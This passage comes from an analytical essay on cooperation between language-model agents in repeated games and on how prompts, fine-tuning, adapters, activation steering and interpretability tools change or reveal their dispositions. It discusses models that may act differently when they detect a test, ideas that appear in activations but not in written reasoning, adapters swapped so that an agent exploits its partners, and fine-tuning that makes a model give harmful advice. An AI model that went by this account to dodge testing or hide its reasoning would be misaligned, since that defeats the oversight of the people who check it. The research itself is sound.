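Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three kinds of agent. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compared only three types, whereas an equilibrium requires that no other program would do better.

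### From readable code to unreadable weights

The agents in these matches put their whole strategy into a short Python program. The code of an ordinary language-model agent, by contrast, might be a few lines that send the conversation to the model and carry out the reply. A partner could read all of it without learning whether the agent reciprocates, because that depends on the model's billions of numerical weights. Even if the weights were published, a partner couldn't tell from reading them what the model would do.

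Some methods for open-source games would work better than others for agents that share their weights. Two agents could compare their weights and instructions and cooperate if everything matched, as Tennenholtz's program does, but further fine-tuning of either agent would break the match. Nobody can currently prove how a large language model will respond to a partner, which rules out FairBot's method. Simulation is more promising because an agent only has to run its partner's model. However, the partner would have to supply its weights and exact prompt, and a model that recognises the simulation as a test might behave differently in it.

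A readable program reveals only its own disposition, not that of the model that wrote it. In the experiment, an agent could submit tit-for-tat in one match and an exploitative program in the next. The partner also needs assurance that the code it reads is the code that runs. A government or a trusted platform might provide that assurance, but cooperation then depends on the third party as well as on transparency.

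### When transparency helps an exploiter

A cooperative agent gains from being readable only if its code gives a partner no better option than cooperating. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't meet this condition, because it retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 3 points in turn and never triggers retaliation. It averages 4 points a round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. A partner that has read the code can do this from round one, without the many rounds it might otherwise take to discover the pattern. Even tit-for-tat can be exploited in a match of ten rounds, where a partner that has read it can cooperate nine times and defect in the last round for 32 points instead of 30.

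An agent that can read its partner's disposition can also exploit a partner that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects on unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner would defect on an unconditional defector, so it doesn't cooperate with partners it could safely exploit. When it plays an unconditional cooperator, PrudentBot gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

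An exploiter may even want others to read its code. An extorter needs its partner to work out that cooperating on unequal terms is still the best reply, and published code makes that clear from the start. It also makes the threat credible, because the partner can see that the program will not back down. The partner's best protection is to commit first to a readable program that refuses unequal terms.

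Knowing a partner's type can undermine cooperation even without extortion. The learning agents of Weis and colleagues, for example, defected on each other once the experimenters told them that their partner was also a learner, which gave them no assurance that it would cooperate. Tennenholtz's program and FairBot get that assurance from their partner's code before they act.

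## Changing and inspecting a disposition in people and in models

A partner has to infer what a person or language model is disposed to do, because neither comes with a short program that the partner could read. The partner also has to consider whether the disposition might change later. People and models differ on both points, largely because their dispositions have different origins.

| | Inherited disposition in people | Trained disposition in a language model |
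|---|---|---|
| What shaped it | Differences in survival and reproduction | Text, example replies and rewards |
| Over what time | Many thousands of years | Usually weeks or months |
| Who chose the criterion | Nobody | The developer, often without reciprocity in mind |
| How it spreads | Parents pass on genes, with variation | Someone copies a file exactly |
| How someone can alter it | Hardly at all, though upbringing changes how it shows | Prompting, fine-tuning or activation steering |
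| What an outsider can read | Conduct, words, face and manner | Conduct and written reasoning, plus weights and activations if the owner allows it |

The contrast is weaker than the table suggests. People learn throughout life, and approval and punishment from others shape them much as rewards shape a trained agent. Parents, teachers and lawmakers decide what to reward, so part of the criterion is chosen for people too. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of promises, favours and grudges, so natural selection and culture indirectly shaped part of a model's disposition. Developers may also have less control than the table suggests, since cooperation rates rose and fell sharply between versions of some models for unknown reasons.

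### Slow change in people

Natural selection changes an inherited disposition only over generations. Breeders estimate the speed with a simple formula:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the difference between the average for parents and the average for the whole population. Cesarini and colleagues found a heritability of about 20 per cent for returning money in the trust game. If the inclination to return favours has a heritability of 20 per cent, and parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations more inclined to do so than the population, the next generation shifts by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation takes 50 generations, or about 1,250 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

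Upbringing and custom can change a person's dispositions within a lifetime, and the differences between societies in ultimatum games suggest that they can have a large effect. But they take years and affect each child differently, and nobody can return an adult to an earlier state.

### Prompts and visible history

A prompt changes a model's behavior immediately. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues stated a selfish goal in the prompt.

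Even the length of the record in the prompt can affect how often a model cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma the models could see. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, answered without written reasoning and cooperated in 99 per cent of moves when it saw one past round, 59 per cent when it saw ten, 71 per cent when it saw twenty, and 25 per cent when it saw eighty. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated, however long the record. But the same Llama model cooperated in only about a fifth of its moves in Affonso's study, so its result here is weak evidence of how it plays elsewhere.

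In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which this sensitivity to long records appears. They compared three versions from each of seven families of open models. The base version had learned only from text, the second had also learned from example replies, and the third had then learned from preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

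The table shows the average change across six games and the cooperation rate in one of them, a three-player donation game with forty rounds visible. The range covers four sizes of benefit.

| Version | Change with 40 visible rounds instead of 2 | Cooperation in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 point | 53–54% |
| After example replies | −8 points | 13–16% |
| After preferences or rewards | −11 points | 9–12% |

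Most of the change came with the example replies. The base versions gave money in slightly over half of their moves whatever the benefit, which is close to what coin tosses would produce. In this game, fine-tuning may therefore have replaced guessing with a real preference for keeping the money, rather than making naturally cooperative models selfish. Guessing can't explain every game, because when one volunteer could provide a benefit for everyone, the base versions volunteered 70 to 81 per cent of the time, and did so less often as the cost of volunteering rose.

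Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical past records, then told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. In the donation game, the fine-tuned models gave only about 5 percentage points more often when another round was likely. In a game about sharing a common resource, the difference was 14 points for models trained on example replies and 25 for those trained on preferences or rewards. Being told that a round is the last can therefore change a model's behaviour in one game and barely affect it in another, which is a further reason not to treat last-round cooperation as evidence of a fixed value.

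### Side effects of fine-tuning, and how training removes cooperation

Fine-tuning lasts longer than a prompt, and it can change more than the developer intended. Affonso points to work by Betley and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In their best-known experiment, GPT-4o learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

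Training a model to cooperate need not do comparable damage. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to cooperate and then compared it with the original. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the two versions' scores differed by one problem. Each version solved 83 of 164 programming tasks, including 13 that the other failed, so the way the model wrote code had changed somewhat despite the equal totals. Neither test would show whether the model had become, for example, less willing to refuse an unfair demand.

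The fine-tuned agents also influenced unmodified agents, which contributed about a quarter more in a public goods game when the group included four fine-tuned agents than when it included none.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove cooperation just as easily, as Piche and colleagues found when they rewarded each model only for its own payoff. Their prompts called the moves A and B and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so the models' initial cooperation did not depend on the word "cooperate". A company could accidentally remove cooperation in the same way by fine-tuning a negotiating agent on the company's profits.

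That experiment removed habits the models had picked up from text and general fine-tuning. Reciprocity that a developer trained deliberately might last longer, although Tennant and colleagues' model lost a trained selfish strategy once the reward changed. Testing this would require taking an agent trained with a method such as Advantage Alignment, rewarding it only for its own payoff against easily exploited partners, and counting the updates before it became greedy.

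Developers can also make fine-tuning exactly reversible. Piche and colleagues stored each agent as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model, and loading a different one changes the disposition. An owner could keep a cooperative adapter and an exploitative one, and swap them between meetings.

### Steering a model towards altruism

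Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without new instructions or retraining. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to these activations while the model writes.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built such vectors for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the cases in which the two kinds of answer clearly differed. The altruism vector x is the average activation for the altruistic answers minus the average for the others. Steering then replaces the activation h with

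h + βx,

where β sets the strength and direction of the push. They applied it at layer 20 of 28.

In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who cannot influence the decision. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Its wording also changed. The word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3, while "kind" showed the opposite pattern.

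Steering the model towards selfishness was much less effective. Giving fell slightly as β was lowered to −2, but stronger negative steering raised it again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction from altruism inside the model. Strong steering in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

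Altruism is the wrong quality to adjust if the aim is reciprocity, because an agent that gives regardless of what its partner does is easy to exploit. Forgiveness is a better candidate. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector and tested it in situations where a partner had earlier betrayed the model or someone else. The rating model scored the steered answers as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, a costly punishment game and a partner choice game. In the trust game, it wrote about rebuilding confidence in measured steps and sent only around $30. Someone who read the explanations without checking the amounts would have wrongly concluded that steering had made the model more forgiving.

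Sun and Zhang also made a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be, which changed the model's predictions about a partner more than the ordinary altruism vector did. If this holds in other models, an owner could adjust an agent's trust in others separately from its own generosity. The evidence so far comes from one small model making single decisions, and the same GPT model both helped select the training answers and rated the results.

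*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a method that can be used both to inspect agents and to control them. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates the agent's activations into 65,536 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can look up which features are active when an agent decides, then strengthen or weaken chosen ones and translate the result back into activations. Goodfire, the company that built the autoencoder, had already removed 3.5 per cent of the features as socially harmful. This makes sense for a tool that lets users steer a model, but an inspector looking for deceit might want the features that were removed.

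### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

Unlike Sun and Zhang, who started with a trait and looked for a matching direction inside the model, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) started with a puzzle about behaviour in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had copies of four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

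Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to inspect the model's earlier layers. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's output into a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped there. They compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, defection was more likely than cooperation through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then climbed to 95 per cent near the end, before falling to 39 per cent at the last layer. In two larger models, the probability also rose late, but the final drop was smaller. The table compares these readings with how the models played. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured play by its distance from mutual defection, from 0 if both players always defect to 2 if both always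 cooperate. Halving the distance gives the cooperation rate if both players cooperate equally often.

| Model | Late peak | Final reading | Cooperation, one-word answers | Cooperation after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 59% | 100% | about 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 82% | 100% | 0% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mistakenly claim that the final readings put the models in the same order as their play after step-by-step reasoning. They describe Llama 3 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale it means mutual defection. The model with the most cooperative reading therefore cooperated least after reasoning. The readings fit the one-word answers better, perhaps because the lens takes its reading before the model has written any reasoning.

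The lens reading for Llama 3 70B was also a poor forecast of its moves. After prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds, the model still gave cooperation a probability of 82 per cent. In actual play against a partner that kept defecting, it defected nearly every time. The lens prompts also lacked the formatting that chat models normally receive, which may account for some of the difference.

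In the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, the probability of cooperation rose to about 99 per cent and stayed there. The lean towards cooperation therefore came from the text the model was first trained on, and instruction tuning restrained it. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that base versions cooperated more. It also suggests caution about Affonso's view that cooperative dispositions come mainly from each developer's fine-tuning, though the largest Claude models may differ from these much smaller ones.

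### One direction that controls the choice

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then tried to control the decision in Llama 3 8B. They found a direction v in its activations by comparing activations from contrasting prompts. Steering along v had the expected effect but soon damaged the model's writing, so they also used a more precise method called clamping. It leaves everything else in the activation unchanged and sets the component along v to a chosen value c:

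h + (c − h·v)v.

Here h·v is the original component, and v has length 1. They did this at a single layer and only at the last word of the prompt. As they raised c from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0 to 92.5 per cent, and the text stayed fluent.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice, but the evidence that it represents cooperation in general is weaker. In the stag hunt, the push that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to hunt hare alone, the less cooperative choice. It had no consistent effect in two other games.

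The direction is also hard to find again. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and got three vectors that closely matched one another but were almost at right angles to the original. Clamping along the new vectors barely worked, with the probability of cooperation never above 51 per cent at c = 30. An outside inspector who followed the same procedure might therefore find a direction that looks right but has little effect on cooperation. They also did not find a compact mechanism, although they call what they found a circuit. Switching off the five components that attended most to the partner's past moves changed the probability of cooperation by only 4 points, compared with 22 when they switched off a whole layer's worth.

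### When the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" disappear

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos next changed the wording but kept the game the same. They removed the statement about the equilibrium, then the name of the game, then rescaled the payoffs, and finally called the moves Circle and Square. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate for one-word answers.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
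|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models nearly always cooperated when the moves had their usual names, but cooperated about half the time or less when the names were neutral. The small model changed in the opposite direction, defecting when it could recognise the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating far more when it could not. So neither the larger models' cooperation nor the small model's defection was a response to the payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the lens test on the small model with neutral names, the late rise disappeared.

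The pattern held in six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral names. The three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 per cent of moves, and Qwen2.5 72B in at most 1 per cent. The models also showed no particular skill at strategy. Across 48 random games of several kinds, Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent, and Llama 3 70B in none.

All four models date from 2024. Affonso's prompts also gave the moves neutral names, and several newer models still cooperated in more than half of their moves, so a reaction to the word "Cooperate" can't explain their cooperation. The two studies show that a tester who uses the familiar words may be measuring the models' response to those words. They don't prove that newer models lack this weakness, because the studies also differ in other ways, including how they described the payoffs and whether the models knew the number of rounds.

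### One defector and its partner

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired different models, using the familiar words. Any two of the larger models cooperated in every round. When Llama 3 8B played any of the larger models, both defected in almost every round. The larger models therefore did respond to their partner, and their cooperation with each other looked unconditional only because neither partner defected.

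Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion and warn that a single defector destroys cooperation in a mixed population. Their experiment tested only pairs, so it can't show what would happen to agents outside the pair. A larger model that stops cooperating with a defector but keeps cooperating with other partners is reciprocating, which is how tit-for-tat spreads among defectors. Cooperation in the population would be in danger only if the larger model treated its next partner according to how the last one behaved.

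### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text seems to offer the most direct view of a disposition. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested how closely the text matches the decision. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies. It was shown the last ten rounds and told that each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another.

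They split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they interrupted the model with two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the partner was using and one about what the model would do. The table compares the probability of a correct answer before any reasoning and at the end. The best move is to defect against the first three partners and cooperate with tit-for-tat.

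| Partner | Identifies partner, before → after | Chooses best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Earlier studies had suggested that reasoning models often settle on an answer early and that the remaining text has little effect. Here the model usually formed its view of the partner first and chose its move only near the end, and removing individual sentences changed what followed. So the text was more than a justification written after the decision.

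The model used its reasoning to exploit unconditional cooperators once it recognised them. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made its play worse. The model often concluded that its partner was a permanent defector when the partner was only retaliating for the model's own defections. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong view of the partner, the model had held the right view earlier and reasoned its way out of it. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.7, steady cooperation is worth 10 points. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation is worth 9.9, so one lapse does little harm, but permanent defection is worth only about 7.3.

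Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also looked for ideas that the model did not write down. They used a method related to the logit lens that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce later. In one round, words about exploitation appeared in these readings 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote any. In about 74 per cent of all rounds, such words appeared in the readings but not in the written reasoning.

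That figure is weak evidence of concealment. The researchers counted a word if it ranked among the top twenty at any point in a long text, so unrelated words had many chances to be counted. They also did not test whether removing these ideas from the activations would change the model's choice. In addition, the prompts used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that these words alone could drive play in older models, including models in the Qwen2.5 family, on which this one is built.

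A model's stated reasoning is therefore useful for finding mistakes, such as misreading a tit-for-tat partner, but it is not enough to establish what the model values. When the larger Claude models write about fairness in the last rounds of Affonso's games, the text could reflect the cause of their cooperation or only accompany it. A researcher could test this by removing the sentences about fairness and checking whether the model's choice changes.

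### How well strangers read people

People's explanations of their actions are also unreliable, since people may not know why they acted. Strangers must therefore judge each other partly by manner. Frank, Gilovich and Regan found that people can predict each other's choices better than chance after half an hour of conversation, and Sparks and colleagues confirmed this. Photographs add little. Conversation may help partly because people make promises during it. A promise can change what someone will do, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the listener detected an existing disposition.

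People are much worse at detecting lies. In a large 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. Someone who called 61 per cent of statements true at random would recognise 39 per cent of lies, so the judges' skill was real but small.

These two rates matter more than an overall score. If 70 per cent of strangers cooperate, an observer who always predicts cooperation is right 70 per cent of the time but cannot tell cooperators from defectors. That score is above the 63 per cent that cooperators in the single-round example needed for both types, yet a population of such observers would trust every defector and soon lose to them.

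Testers can examine a model far more thoroughly than a person, because they can put the same copy in the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier trials. If it never defects in those trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true defection rate in that situation is below 0.3 per cent. But the result holds only for the weights, prompt and visible history in the test, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

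### Does easy modification make an agent more trustworthy?

One argument for modifiable agents is that developers can correct their mistakes. If an agent misreads retaliation as hostility, its developer can find the fault, fix it, test the new version in the situations where the old one failed, and then update every copy. A person with the same habit may take years to change, and a partner can tell whether the change is real only through further dealings. An owner who can repair an agent also has less reason to deny its faults.

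The honest manager in Frank's shopkeeper example can't switch off their guilt on the day a large sum passes through the shop, but the owner of an AI agent can switch off its cooperative disposition when a similar opportunity arises. The agent's partner therefore has to trust the owner's incentives, whatever the agent's present disposition.

Suppose two agents have been cooperating with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, and that any betrayal ends cooperation permanently. Betrayal in an ordinary round gains the owner 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3), for an expected loss of 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 points. If one deal has payoffs m times as large as usual, betrayal gains 2m points in that round, so the owner profits from switching the agent to defection when m is above 4. A long record of cooperation in ordinary rounds doesn't protect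 the partner from this, and may even be why the partner agreed to the large deal.

People can also betray each other over large sums, and their dispositions can change after a promotion, a debt or a bribe. But a change in one employee doesn't change the others, whereas one update can make every copy of an agent betray its partners on the same day.

An owner could reassure partners by promising not to change the agent and letting them verify that it hasn't changed. The owner could, for example, publish a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Partners would also need assurance that this file is the one running. Even that would not be enough, because the clamping experiment moved the choice from certain defection to 92.5 per cent cooperation without changing the weights. The check would also have to cover the prompt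 and the software that runs the model.

A deposit changes the incentive directly. In the example, a deal ten times the usual size makes betrayal worth 20 − 8 = 12 points, so the owner would no longer profit from it if a third party held more than 12 of the owner's points and gave them to the partner after a betrayal. The third party would have to recognise a betrayal, which is easy when the moves are called C and D but much harder in a negotiation.

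Freezing an agent completely would also prevent its owner from repairing it. A compromise is to allow changes only after notice, so that partners can test the new version or leave before it takes effect. But if partners don't expect to cooperate with the new version, both sides will know when the old version plays its last round, which gives them a reason to defect before the change.
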